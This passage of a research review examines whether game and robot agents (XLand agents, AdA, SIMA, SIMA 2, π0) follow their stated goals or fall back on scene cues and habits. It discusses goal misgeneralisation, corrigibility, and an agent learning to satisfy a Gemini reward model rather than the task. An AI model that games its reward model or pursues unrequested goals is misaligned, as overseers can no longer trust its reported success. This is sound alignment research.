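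A commenter in the same online discussion argued that the agents were using the goal input only as information about how to get reward, and concluded that this method wouldn't produce *corrigible* agents, ones that accept correction from people. The experiments can't settle the matter, because in XLand the reward always matches the stated goal.

### Habits that no goal requested

The clearest sign of a residual preference in XLand comes from a game with two spheres. The agent's goal was to put either the purple or the yellow sphere on an orange floor, and the other player's was to put the yellow sphere on a grey floor. The spheres were equally far from the agent, which could see all the target floors from the start. Choosing purple avoided a conflict, but the agent's goal didn't favour either sphere.

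Stooke and colleagues saved 13 copies of the final-generation agent at different stages of training and ran 1,000 episodes for every pairing. When an agent played a copy of itself, it chose the sphere that avoided conflict more often the longer it had trained. This didn't raise its average return. The goal allowed either choice and neither scored much better, so the agent seems to have developed a tendency that the goal input didn't specify.

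The experiment doesn't exclude a simpler explanation. All the episodes took place in a single world, and the sphere without a conflict was always purple. A growing preference for purple, or for that side of the room, would have produced the same trend in games between copies. The agent also couldn't observe the other player's goal, so it would have had to infer from the player's movements which sphere to avoid. Swapping the colours, or leaving the other player out, would help show whether the agent was avoiding conflict.

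Even if it was, this could be a strategy for earning reward rather than a preference that competes with the goal. Fighting over an object wastes time under many goals, so training may have taught the agent to avoid it in general. Early agents that didn't avoid conflict scored lower against better-trained opponents.

In a version of the game of chicken, the agents' behavior seemed to depend on who they were playing against. Each agent could either cooperate or try to dominate, and neither earned anything if both tried to dominate. As training progressed, agents became more cooperative with copies of themselves but tended to dominate versions with much less training, which a fixed preference for cooperation would not explain.

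Stooke and colleagues also report that the agent seeks out other players to find out what they are doing, irrespective of "its goal". The phrase probably refers to the agent's own goal, although it could refer to the other player's. The habit makes sense in competitive games, where another player can end the agent's reward at any moment. It would count as a residual preference that conflicts with the goal only if it persisted when the other player was irrelevant and the detour reduced the agent's reward. Stooke and colleagues don't report testing this.

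When the agent has no obvious way to reach its goal, it often throws objects around. In one world without a ramp, a slab it had thrown landed against a higher floor. The agent froze the slab in place, walked up it and reached its target. DeepMind says that such behaviours often look accidental but occur consistently, and that it is hard to tell what the agent intends. Each later generation began by imitating the one before, so the habit might partly come from the first two generations, which earned reward for changing things, but no experiment tested this.

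### An assumption that varied goals did not correct

In some of the hand-made tasks, the target object lay across a chasm, and an agent that fell in couldn't get out. The agent could have built a ramp to cross it. It earned some reward when the gap was smaller but none when it was larger. Stooke and colleagues report that their agents fell into the chasm. No training world contained a place where an agent could get trapped, and the researchers suggest that the agents act as if this can't happen.

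The agent seems to understand the goal and head for the right object, but with a false belief about the ground in between. More goals of the same kind would not have corrected this belief, because in worlds without traps it is true under every goal. A few worlds with inescapable pits might have corrected it, even with far fewer goals.

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher and later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, gave a similar account of the whole project in the newsletter *Building agents that know how to experiment*. As a rough rule, Shah expects an agent to cope with changes to a feature only if it varied widely in training. XLand varied its goals and landscapes, so its agents could handle new goals and landscapes of a similar type. Its physical rules stayed the same throughout, though the later XLand 2.0 tasks began to vary them.

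Shah therefore predicted that the agents would fail outside XLand unless the new environment looked very similar. Shah also expected them to fail at goals that XLand's language can't express, such as "move all the pyramids near each other", because they had never encountered "all". In a world with one pyramid of each colour, a user could get round this by asking for each of the three pairs of pyramids to be near each other, joined with "and". That goal would have the same three-predicate form as many training goals, but the user would have to work out what "all" meant.

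## The Adaptive Agent: learning hidden rules across trials

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), a successor to the XLand agents that has to discover how its world works as well as reach its goal. AdA receives its goal as an input, as the earlier agents did, but it also observes its reward and remembers earlier attempts at the same task. The goal input and the reward therefore both give it information about what to do, and the two were always consistent during training.

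### Rules that turn objects into other objects

AdA trained in XLand 2.0, which adds *production rules* to the original worlds. Each rule has a condition, such as near(yellow sphere, black cube), and a list of objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and the listed objects appear. A training task may require triggering up to four rules in sequence. It also contains dead ends, which can use up a needed object and produce a useless one.

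XLand 2.0 can generate at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, but little of that variety is in the goals. Each goal is now a single predicate or its negation, without "and" or "or". There are four relations, and each of a predicate's two arguments can be the player or one of 12 kinds of object, so a single-player goal can take at most 2 × 4 × 13 × 13 = 1,352 forms. The original XLand language allowed more than 10¹⁸ goals.

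The task generator also links the goal to the rules. It picks a goal, adds a chain of rules that produces the goal's objects, and then adds dead-end rules that produce only distractors. An agent that could read every rule might often guess the goal's objects from where the chain ends, but not whether the goal is to hold them or put them near something.

### What the agent is shown

| Information | Form in which AdA receives it | What the designers can hide |
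|---|---|---|
| Goal | Six numbers: the relation, whether it is negated, and the shape and colour of two objects | Nothing |
| Production rules | Up to 16, in a similar code | A whole rule, an object wherever it occurs in the rules, or the relation in a condition |
| Reward | The reward from the previous step | Nothing |
| Surroundings | A small first-person image, plus data on its last action and its grip | Nothing, but much is out of view |
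| Timing | Trials left and time left | Nothing |

A *trial* is one attempt at the task and lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then returns to its starting state, except for the direction the agent faces, and AdA tries again with its memory intact. Each training episode consisted of one to six trials of the same task and began with an empty memory. AdA's weights don't change during a test, so any improvement from one trial to the next comes from what it remembers.

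AdA appears to ignore the input that tells it how many trials remain. Its first-trial scores were almost identical whether the number was one or eight, although an agent with eight trials could give up some of its score in the first to explore more. Bauer and colleagues suggest that ignoring the number may be the best policy in these tasks, or that training gave AdA too little incentive to use it.

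### Curriculum and distillation

As in the original XLand, an automatic curriculum selects the training tasks. The main version adapts prioritized level replay, the method described earlier that stores levels with high estimated regret. It estimates regret from errors in AdA's own predictions of future reward. If v_t is the return predicted at step t, the error is

|r_t + γv_{t+1} − v_t|.

The curriculum counts only errors in the last trial, because errors in earlier trials may just reflect exploration. This version clearly outperformed random selection. It also outperformed a filter like the one in the original XLand, especially when AdA had many trials.

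Like the later XLand agents, AdA spent the first 4 billion of its 100 billion training steps partly imitating another agent, in this case a smaller one. Large networks needed this *distillation*. On two-player tasks, the largest network did much worse than a small one when both trained from scratch, but clearly better when both had a teacher.

### One task over several trials

In a test task called "Wrong pair disappears", AdA's goal is to hold a black cube, but the world contains none at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects that AdA needs. The terrain also has one-way drops, so AdA may be unable to undo a wrong turn.

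With only one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations and comes across either the solution or the dead end. Once it has found the solution, it collects the right objects more efficiently in later trials. With eight trials, its score in the last one is close to that of a copy of AdA trained further on the test tasks. Bauer and colleagues don't measure how much the goal input and the feedback each contribute, but the information available at each stage limits how much each could contribute.

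| Stage | What the goal input can supply | What feedback can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rule takes effect | AdA needs a black cube and must hold it | Nothing yet |
| After combining the wrong pair | The task is still unfinished | These objects disappear without producing the cube |
| After combining the right pair | The new cube is the object to pick up | This pair makes the cube, and holding it earns reward |
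| In later trials | The same goal, which AdA could now also infer from memory | Which objects to fetch, and by what route |

Feedback here includes what AdA sees and the reward it receives. An agent that correctly interpreted its goal could solve this task without observing any reward, because it would see the cube appear and pick it up. After the first success, an agent could also succeed without the goal input by repeating whatever had earned reward, much as the robot models π0 and π0.5 could ignore their instructions once the arm was moving.

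Four other test tasks have the same layout, goal and number of hidden rules, so they look identical at the start. They differ only in what the agent can discover. For example, one requires a single rule, while another requires all three. If AdA's behaviour comes to differ systematically between these tasks, the difference must come from feedback.

A further pair instead varies only the goal. It resembles the two-cube test in the original XLand, except that AdA has to choose its path after both cubes have gone out of sight. With few trials, AdA scored lower when the goal was the yellow cube on the right than when it was the black cube on the left. Bauer and colleagues suggest that it had acquired a bias towards black cubes or towards objects on its left. This is a failure of fidelity and possibly a residual preference, but AdA may have forgotten where the yellow cube was and fallen back on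 a default. Swapping the cubes would separate the effect of colour from that of side, and keeping them in view would test whether memory was the problem.

AdA corrected the error and went to the yellow cube in the second trial after observing a human expert control its body in the first. The goal input was the same in both trials, so AdA's choice depended on its recent experience as well as its stated goal.

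### Scores and the comparison with people

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks with combinations of goal and rules that it had not seen in training. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of the tasks. On the first trial, it performed as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at acting immediately.

They also recruited 100 people to play 30 hand-designed tasks. After 23 practice tasks, each person attempted each of the 30 tasks once, with one, two, three, five or eight trials. Technical problems left 3.4% of the 3,000 episodes incomplete, so about 19 people completed each combination of task and number of trials. Both the people and AdA improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as the people did.

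The comparison isn't exact, because the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores, but they also saw sharper images than AdA and had unlimited time to read the goal and any visible rules. AdA couldn't solve one task that people could, which required pushing two objects together with a third. People failed a task that AdA solved, which involved handling eight objects on a narrow plateau with all the rules visible, probably because it required such precise control.

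### More tasks, larger networks and longer memory

Bauer and colleagues compared agents trained on 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds and 50,000 games) with agents trained on 25 billion (50,000 worlds and 500,000 games). Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher, especially on the tasks where agents did worst, and the larger of two networks benefited more from the extra tasks.

This result shows little about the effect of adding goals. Even the smaller pool averages at least 37 games per possible single-player goal, so the larger pool mostly adds new rules, objects and terrain.

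The complexity of the training worlds mattered as well as the number of tasks. In another experiment, one set of agents trained in varied worlds and another in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements, so both had at least 200 million tasks. Among agents trained in the empty room, performance fell as the Transformer, the part that provides AdA's memory, grew beyond 42 million parameters, while among those trained in varied worlds it kept improving up to at least 75 million. The two sets had different teachers, which may explain some of this gap.

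In the main task pool, performance rose steadily as the Transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million parameters when every network trained for the same number of steps. When every network used the same total computation, performance peaked at about 57 million parameters. Extending the memory from 600 to 4,200 steps also improved performance, even in episodes of at most 1,500 steps.

Larger networks and longer memories helped more when AdA had more trials. In the first trial, AdA has its goal and its general skills but has barely begun to learn the hidden rules. Scaling therefore improved how AdA used experience more than it improved its first attempts. Training on up to 24 trials instead of six further improved its use of experience and allowed it to keep improving in episodes of more than 30 minutes.

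### If the stated goal and the reward disagreed

Suppose AdA's goal input specifies holding the black cube, but the environment rewards it only for holding the yellow one. Two agents that behaved identically in training would act differently here. One that follows its goal input would hold the black cube in every trial and get no reward, while one that follows reward would start with the black cube, give up on it, come across the yellow one and go straight to it in later trials.

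Let g be the stated goal and g* the goal that actually earns reward. After a history h of observations and rewards, an ideal reasoner would judge each possible goal g′ by

P(g* = g′ | g, h) ∝ P(g* = g′ | g) × P(h | g* = g′).

In AdA's training, the stated goal g was always the rewarded goal g*, so P(g* = g | g) = 1 and every other goal has probability zero. An ideal reasoner could not raise a probability of zero, however much reward it observed. If reward conflicted with the stated goal, the reasoner would be observing something it considered impossible, so its training leaves its response undefined.

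Adding a few training episodes with a wrongly stated goal would change this completely. Rewards in XLand have no noise, so if the agent held the black cube for one step and got no reward, that would prove the stated goal was wrong, even if only one training goal in a million had been misstated. But a real network would need enough of these episodes to affect its training.

One reason to expect AdA to follow the reward is that repeating whatever earned reward works for every goal. But the goal input is AdA's best guide before the first reward arrives, so AdA has also had plenty of practice in using it. The earlier agent also kept following a wrong partner around coloured spheres despite being penalised, which is a reason not to assume that AdA would follow the reward.

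Bauer and colleagues don't report a test in which the stated goal and the reward disagree, and no one else appears to have published one for an agent of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from language models. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models records of earlier attempts and their rewards. Flipping, randomising or removing the rewards barely changed how much the models improved. AdA was trained specifically to improve over repeated rewarded trials, so it may depend on reward much more.

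The conflict could arise without anyone stating a wrong goal. If a user ran AdA with its reward input left at zero, AdA would reach its goal and receive no reward, which never happened in training. It might stay there or leave to look for something else.

### Open versions of XLand

DeepMind did not release XLand, but Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built a free version on a flat grid, *XLand-MiniGrid*. It runs at millions of steps per second and comes with sets of a million or more tasks, but it lacks XLand's complex terrain, other players and combined goals. By default it hides both the goal and the rules, so the agent must work out what to do from the objects around it and from reward. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses it with the goal and rules hidden, and gives a single reward at the end of a successful episode.

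In one experiment, Nikulin and colleagues left some types of goal out of training and then tested agents on 4,096 tasks with those goals. The agents did much worse on them than on familiar types, even in the simplest set of tasks. Because the goals were hidden, the result shows how well agents discover an unfamiliar goal, not whether they can read one. In another experiment, the researchers showed the agent its goal and rules, trained it on 65,536 tasks and tested it on 1,024 new ones. It solved simple tasks but scored close to zero on at least a fifth of the new tasks.

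Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, had more success with a similar agent in a simpler, one-room layout. After 25 billion steps with the goal and rules visible, it handled new tasks quite well on the first attempt. They wanted to record gradual learning, so they then masked this input to stop the agent from solving tasks immediately. The masking removed the goal and the rules together, so we can't tell from it how much the agent relied on either. An easy way to test its reliance on the goal would be to give it a false goal while leaving the rules correct.

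The recordings cover 28,876 tasks and 2.5 billion episodes. A network trained to predict the next action in such recordings improved on unseen tasks without being told the goal, but only slightly. On the simpler of the two datasets, its average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes.

In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) removes the goal input, arguing that it is unsuitable when the goal is unknown, impossible to encode or encoded in a way the agent can't interpret. A second agent searches for goals that are hard but achievable, and the main agent has to discover each one from reward over several episodes. On held-out tasks, the main agent's average return rose up to threefold over 30 episodes, although it earned no reward on 60% of the tasks in two of the three sets. Training on many goals can therefore produce an agent that learns what to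 do from reward alone.

The training goals also affected the agent's later performance. One version trained on goals about how many of each object the grid contained, and another on goals that specified the agent's position and the exact layout. Pappalardo gave both versions 20 episodes to adapt to a task that involved unlocking a door. The first version averaged a return of 0.75 and the second 0.02. In a large empty room, where the agent only had to reach a particular square, the second version did better on average, though the results varied widely between training runs.

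## SIMA and SIMA 2: game agents that follow language instructions

XLand and AdA agents receive their goals as codes and learn from rewards. SIMA, another DeepMind agent, receives ordinary English sentences and learns by copying people. It therefore faces the problems with human play described earlier. Players habitually pursue particular goals in particular scenes, and their recent movements reveal their current goal. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA and tested whether it uses its instructions. Its successor, SIMA 2, is much more capable, but its published tests show less about how much the instructions control it.

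### How SIMA learned

SIMA stands for Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent. Abi Raad and colleagues collected recordings of people playing in more than ten 3D environments. Some were commercial games, such as the space exploration game No Man's Sky and the Viking survival game Valheim. Others were research environments, including a simulated house full of objects. SIMA receives an instruction and the screen image a human player would see, and it responds with key presses and mouse movements. Google DeepMind (2024) explained that the aim was to follow instructions rather than to get high scores.

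Most of the instructions took less than about ten seconds to carry out. The agent learned more than 600 skills, such as turning left or climbing a ladder (Google DeepMind, *SIMA 2*, 2025). Its network combined pretrained image and video models with new parts. The agent learned language from scratch, which limited its vocabulary to the words in its training recordings (SIMA Team, *SIMA 2*, 2025).

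SIMA learned mainly by predicting people's next actions. Beyond the most basic skills, an agent's accuracy at predicting actions in new recordings was at best weakly related to how well it played. This fits the earlier finding that a network can predict a driver's actions better and still drive worse, although Abi Raad and colleagues don't test whether the same explanation applies to SIMA.

### Two ways of pairing words with actions

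For some recordings, a person played freely, and someone later wrote instructions to match what the player had done. For others, one person, the *setter*, watched the screen and gave instructions, and another, the *solver*, carried them out in the game.

A setter's instruction affects what the solver does, but an annotator's label can't affect play that has already happened. Suppose a player in Valheim sets off to find her boat, comes across some raspberries and picks them, and an annotator labels the whole stretch "gather raspberries". Her movements would have been the same if he had written "find the boat". A solver told at the start to "gather raspberries" would have looked for bushes, but one told to "find the boat" would have headed for the shore.

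As before, do(g) means setting the instruction to g, regardless of what came before. Changing the instruction affects the player's actions when a setter instructs a solver, but not when labels are added afterwards, in which case P(a | s, do(g)) = P(a | s). The SIMA Team draw the same distinction and call the two-person recordings "more causally correct".

An agent trained on labels added afterwards can still learn to respond to instructions. It learns to predict the player's actions from the scene and the label, and the label often helps. The label can then cause the agent's behaviour even though it didn't cause the player's. But the agent may learn the wrong response. From the raspberry recording, it would learn to respond to "gather raspberries" by walking towards the boat until it finds some.

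The two-person method doesn't guarantee that an agent will use its instructions either. The setter sees the same screen as the solver, and if setters always ask for whatever is most obvious, the agent can still infer the goal from the screen. The method helps most when setters ask for unexpected things, or for different things in the same place.

For SIMA 2, the SIMA Team also gave players a written instruction, such as "Craft a stone axe", and a saved point in a game to start from. Because the team chose both, it could pair one starting point with several instructions.

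### Testing whether the words matter

The same problem can spoil a test. In an example from Abi Raad and colleagues, an agent that sees a knife, a cutting board and a carrot may cut the carrot without being told to. They concluded that a test scene should allow many different actions, and that testers should ideally try several instructions from the same starting state. Their full set contained 1,485 tasks in seven environments.

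To test how well an agent could do without language, the researchers trained one with no language input and evaluated it the same way. It did much worse than SIMA in all seven environments. An agent that ignored its instructions would have no obvious advantage over one trained without them, so SIMA must have been using its instructions. The evidence is a little weaker because the researchers trained the no-language agent only once and SIMA three times.

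A comparison with people used a separate set of tasks from No Man's Sky, ranging from walking forward to identifying new animals with a scanner.

| Player | Success rate in No Man's Sky |
|---|---|
| Agent trained without language | 11% |
| SIMA | 34% |
| Expert humans | 60% |

The no-language agent succeeded about a third as often as SIMA, presumably on tasks that the scene suggested or that players often did anyway. SIMA outperformed it by 23 percentage points, nearly half of the experts' 49-point margin over the same agent.

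The experts' score is low partly because the judges were strict. They failed anyone who did something irrelevant before completing the task, such as a person who opened the starship menu when told to recharge a mining beam. This rule also makes the test sensitive to some residual preferences, since an agent that always collected a little carbon before following its instructions would fail almost every task. But the score doesn't show whether SIMA failed in the other 66% of cases because it ignored the instruction, misunderstood it or lacked the skill to carry it out.

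Two tests in the research environments come closer to separating these possibilities. In the first, the scene contains distractor objects, and the episode ends in failure if the agent interacts with one of them. Suppose the instruction is "lift the green cube" and there are three other cubes. An agent that ignores colour and lifts one cube after another will eventually lift the green one, so it would score 100% if wrong lifts were allowed. If the first wrong lift ends the episode, it scores 25%.

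The second test resembles the goal change in XLand: the agent receives one goal and then a different one before it has finished.

Abi Raad and colleagues report the results of both tests only in averages over many tasks, which don't show how often SIMA touched the wrong object or whether it dropped its old goal as reliably as the XLand agents did. SIMA's fidelity in these cases is therefore much less certain than its responsiveness.

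### Strengthening the instruction with classifier-free guidance

When SIMA plays, it uses classifier-free guidance, as the Minecraft agent STEVE-1 does. Rearranged, the formula given earlier is

scores = (scores with instruction) + λ × (scores with instruction − scores without it).

Suppose an agent in a forest has the instruction "gather raspberries". It can chop a tree or walk to a raspberry bush, and most players in that spot chop the tree. The table shows invented scores.

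| Scores used | Tree | Bush | Probability of going to the bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.0 | 0.5 | 8% |
| With the instruction, λ = 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 40% |
| With the instruction, λ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.15 | 66% |
| With the instruction, λ = 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 85% |

In the second row, the instruction raises the probability of going to the bush from 8% to 40%, but the agent still usually chops the tree. The instruction lowered the tree's score by 1.0 and raised the bush's by 1.1. With λ = 1, the agent applies these changes a second time, which makes it more likely to go to the bush than to chop the tree.

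Abi Raad and colleagues compared SIMA with and without guidance in three research environments. Without guidance, SIMA did noticeably worse but still clearly better than the no-language agent. The unguided agent therefore responded to instructions, but they probably influenced it less than its users would want, as in the second row of the table. This may be partly because the labels on the recordings often describe only some of what a player did, in which case even a perfect imitator would give the other actions a substantial probability.

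Guidance might also help simply by making the agent choose its highest-scoring action more consistently, even if habit wasn't competing with the instruction. If the agent's scores without an instruction are all equal, guidance only multiplies the gaps between its scores with an instruction by 1 + λ. Comparing guidance with an agent whose scores with an instruction are simply multiplied by 1 + λ would separate the two effects.

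Guidance can't correct a misunderstanding of the instruction. If a robot has learned to go to the door when it hears "red", the difference between its scores with and without the instruction favors going to the door, so a larger λ would send it there more reliably.

### What training on more games added

Abi Raad and colleagues also trained a specialist agent for each environment, using only the recordings from that environment. On average, SIMA scored 67% higher than the specialists. SIMA and the specialists all started with the same pretrained image and video models, so the gain came from the additional recordings. It could have come from the variety of games or the larger amount of data.

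Other agents trained on every environment except one and then played in that one. They almost always beat the no-language agent, even though that agent had trained in every environment. In Goat Simulator 3, where the player is a goat, such an agent did about as well as the specialist, and the image and video models hadn't trained on this game either. The agent new to the game was better at common skills, while the specialist was better at skills specific to the game.

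These results give the optimistic hypothesis some support. An agent that had tied "go down the hill" to the layout of one game could not have followed that instruction in another. But the agents also relied on features the games shared. Abi Raad and colleagues point out that colours look the same across games and the left mouse button usually grabs things.

Performance also fell overall when the researchers replaced the pretrained image and video models with one trained from scratch, although in three of the seven environments the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

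### SIMA 2 and its Gemini core

SIMA 2 is a vision-language-action model built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general-purpose model. It writes text, and a program converts part of that text into key presses and mouse movements. The rest can be replies to the user or private reasoning. For example, when told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, SIMA 2 first reasoned that this meant the red house, then went there.

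The SIMA Team trained SIMA 2 in two stages. In the first, it learned by imitation from a mixture of human gameplay, Gemini's ordinary training data and a small set of *bridge data*. To make the bridge data, the team took high-quality gameplay recordings and had the larger Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue that fitted the actions, because people don't usually write down their reasoning while they play. The bridge data also included moments when the player did nothing after completing a task, so that SIMA 2 would learn to stop.

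The second stage was reinforcement learning. Each task had a starting point in a game, an instruction and a program that checked the result. Some tasks gave extra rewards for following instructions and for being controllable, though the team don't specify which behaviours earned them. To create the tasks, the team placed people at random points in the games and asked them to suggest several things to do. If the agent receives several of these suggestions at the same starting point, it can't infer the instruction from the scene alone.

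The tests were also stricter than SIMA's. In many of them, on-screen text showed that the agent had done the task, for example by opening the right menu. The SIMA Team now required this text to remain for several seconds where that made sense, so that an agent couldn't pass by briefly opening the menu on its way to something else. Some tasks limited the number of actions the agent could take after finishing. In others, the agent received a new instruction as soon as it completed the last one, and had to complete the whole series.

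An agent that keeps gathering wood after it has enough is going beyond its instruction, so the stopping test can detect one kind of residual preference. The test misses preferences that affect only how the agent carries out a task. And because SIMA 2 practised standing still after finishing, a pass may show only that it learned this habit.

### Results in familiar and unfamiliar games

In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA's success rate and came close to that of experienced players. Particle.news' *DeepMind Unveils SIMA 2* reports success rates of about 65% for SIMA 2 and 31% for SIMA. The agents and the human players had time limits, some as short as three seconds, and the humans did better without the limits.

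The SIMA Team also tested both agents in ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, and in Minecraft, using 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark. Neither agent had trained on either game. SIMA 2 beat SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in each. In Minecraft, SIMA completed only two kinds of task, collecting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks of 26 kinds.

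These tasks are hard for beginners. People who had played other video games, but not ASKA or Minecraft, succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team warn against reading too much into the comparison with the agents, because people tended to run out of time, whereas the agents tended to search in the wrong places.

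The SIMA Team do not report a no-language test for SIMA 2 or mention classifier-free guidance, so there is no comparison of its behaviour with and without an instruction. The 11% from the original test is a poor substitute, because the games, tasks and scoring have changed. Gemini may also be much better than the first no-language agent at guessing what a player would do next. A model trained on text about Minecraft can guess without an instruction that a player holding an axe in front of a tree will chop it.

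### Varied goals or language pretraining

Neither Gemini's knowledge nor training on many games was enough by itself to produce SIMA 2's results. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of tasks across the training environments and Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after the SIMA Team had put considerable work into their prompts. The models probably understood "chop down the tree" but couldn't work the controls well enough to do it, so their low scores don't mean that they ignored their instructions. SIMA had practised with the controls in many games but knew only the language in its recordings.

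Some of SIMA 2's abilities almost certainly come from pretraining. The instructions in its gameplay training were all in English, yet it can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and can treat a picture of an axe followed by one of a tree as an instruction. It also kept most of Gemini's other abilities, although its test scores were lower than the original model's by 8% in coding, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science.

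Following a French instruction shows that SIMA 2 doesn't need the exact words used in its training, but it could still have learned the wrong meaning for those words. If training on games had taught it to treat "the red ball" as "the ball by the door", it could easily make the same mistake with the French phrase, because it represents the English and French phrases in similar ways.

For the rest of the improvement, the published results don't separate the effects of SIMA 2's different network, extra games, bridge data and stage of reinforcement learning. SIMA 2 also improved on SIMA in ASKA, a game so new that Gemini's training data can't have covered it nearly as much as Minecraft, so knowledge of a particular game can't be the whole explanation. To measure the effect of varied goals directly, researchers could train two copies of the same Gemini model on equal amounts of gameplay, one with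 many instructions per scene and the other with only one, then move the named objects and compare the results.

In one demonstration, Gemini Pro read the user's messages and issued its own instructions to SIMA 2. The user told the agent to do the opposite of whatever came next, and then said "jump". The agent stayed on the ground, whereas one that merely repeated the movements associated with a word would have jumped. This may not be a strong test of SIMA 2's fidelity to instructions, because Gemini Pro could have worked out the opposite itself and passed on an ordinary command of the kind SIMA 2 usually obeys.

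### Gemini as task setter and judge

SIMA 2 can also learn in a new game without further human recordings, using two more Gemini models. The process works as follows.

1. A *task setter* looks at the game and gives SIMA 2 an instruction that it can probably carry out from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. A *reward model* watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
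4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The SIMA Team first tried this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, so the task setter played no part. SIMA 2 at first succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

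The reward model gave both those scores and the training rewards, so some of the gain could come from the agent learning what the reward model scores highly. The team had adjusted the reward model's scoring rules to agree with people's preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. An error shared by the agent and the reward model, which are both Gemini models, would be especially hard to notice. If both took "go near the food store" to mean touching it, training would never correct the mistake.

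A second experiment provides more independent evidence. This time the task setter chose the tasks, focusing on skills that help a player advance in the game. When people then instructed the agent by hand, it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The reward model also penalizes unnecessary actions, which should discourage detours and other unrequested habits. But the choice of tasks might encourage some. An agent trained to gather, craft and build could develop a tendency to pursue progress in the game. The test wouldn't have revealed this, because people only asked the agent to do things that advanced the game. A better test would be to ask it to stand in a field and do nothing while useful materials lay nearby.

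The task setter is also limited as a source of varied goals because it chooses tasks to suit the current scene, which may make its instructions as easy to guess as a human setter's. The SIMA Team can change the kinds of task the setter chooses by rewriting its prompt, so they could tell it to return to the same saved point and ask for something different each time.

### Generated worlds

The supply of games limits this kind of training. DeepMind has been developing an alternative, the Genie models, which generate explorable worlds from a text description or an image and update the picture as the user moves. Google DeepMind (2024) suggested that Genie 2 could give future agents a "limitless curriculum" of new worlds.

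The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, where it navigated to named places despite having trained only in games and research environments. The team then ran the self-improvement process in urban worlds, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. SIMA 2's scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most of the test tasks, which took place in natural landscapes and included finding a red mushroom.

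This is good evidence that the skill of finding things carries over to new surroundings, although the scores again came from the Gemini reward model. It's weaker evidence about the goal input, because an agent in a sweet shop could guess that lollipops are the target. For the goal input, the number of tasks in each world matters more than the number of worlds, as with the million houses earlier.

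TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes Google as saying that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal" in tests with SIMA. If Genie 3 had access to the goal, it might generate events that helped achieve it, and the agent could appear to succeed even if its choices had little effect on the result.

DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a successor to SIMA 2 by early December 2026. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes work with game developers on new kinds of gameplay. In October, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a new world model with sound, better physics and more natural human movement. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* product page mentions worlds where agents like SIMA can learn skills, but only as a future application, and gives no results for such agents.

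The page describes an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon plans a task and passes each step as a caption to Genie 4, the simulator, while the simulation runs. A video of a robot completing the task would therefore be poor evidence that a robot policy had followed an instruction, since Genie 4 might have generated the successful outcome from the caption.

Genie 4 could still be useful for testing agents. Users can change a running world with a sentence, so a tester could move the object named in an instruction away from its usual place without reprogramming a game. For now, such tests would have to be short, because Genie 4 supports only a few minutes of interaction. Objects can also change or disappear as the simulation goes on, so an agent told to reach a red ball might fail because the ball had changed color.

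## Robot policies tested with changed instructions

Robot policies that follow language mostly learn by imitation, as SIMA did. Testers can rearrange a robot's tabletop more easily than a commercial game, so in 2026 several groups tested policies by changing the instruction in a fixed scene or moving the objects under the same instruction.

The policies in these tests are vision-language-action models, including π0 and its successor π0.5. Many of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. In three groups (Spatial, Object and Long), each scene has only one task. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene.

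### Success without instructions

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three released models on LIBERO with their instructions and then without them.

| Model | Success with instructions | Success without instructions | Success without instructions on LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

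OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.2% of its LIBERO-Object attempts with no instruction, almost the same as with one. Fang and colleagues call this reliance on the scene a *vision shortcut*. The low score for π0 is harder to interpret because these models had always received an instruction in training. An empty instruction is unfamiliar and could disrupt a policy whether or not it normally uses the words.

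Lian and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a separate model that never received instructions. On 24 RoboCasa benchmark tasks, in which a humanoid robot works at a tabletop, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with instructions. A policy can therefore get 93% of the usual score on these tasks from the scene alone. This doesn't show how much the ordinary model relies on its instructions, because a model that used every word of them might also score 47.8%.

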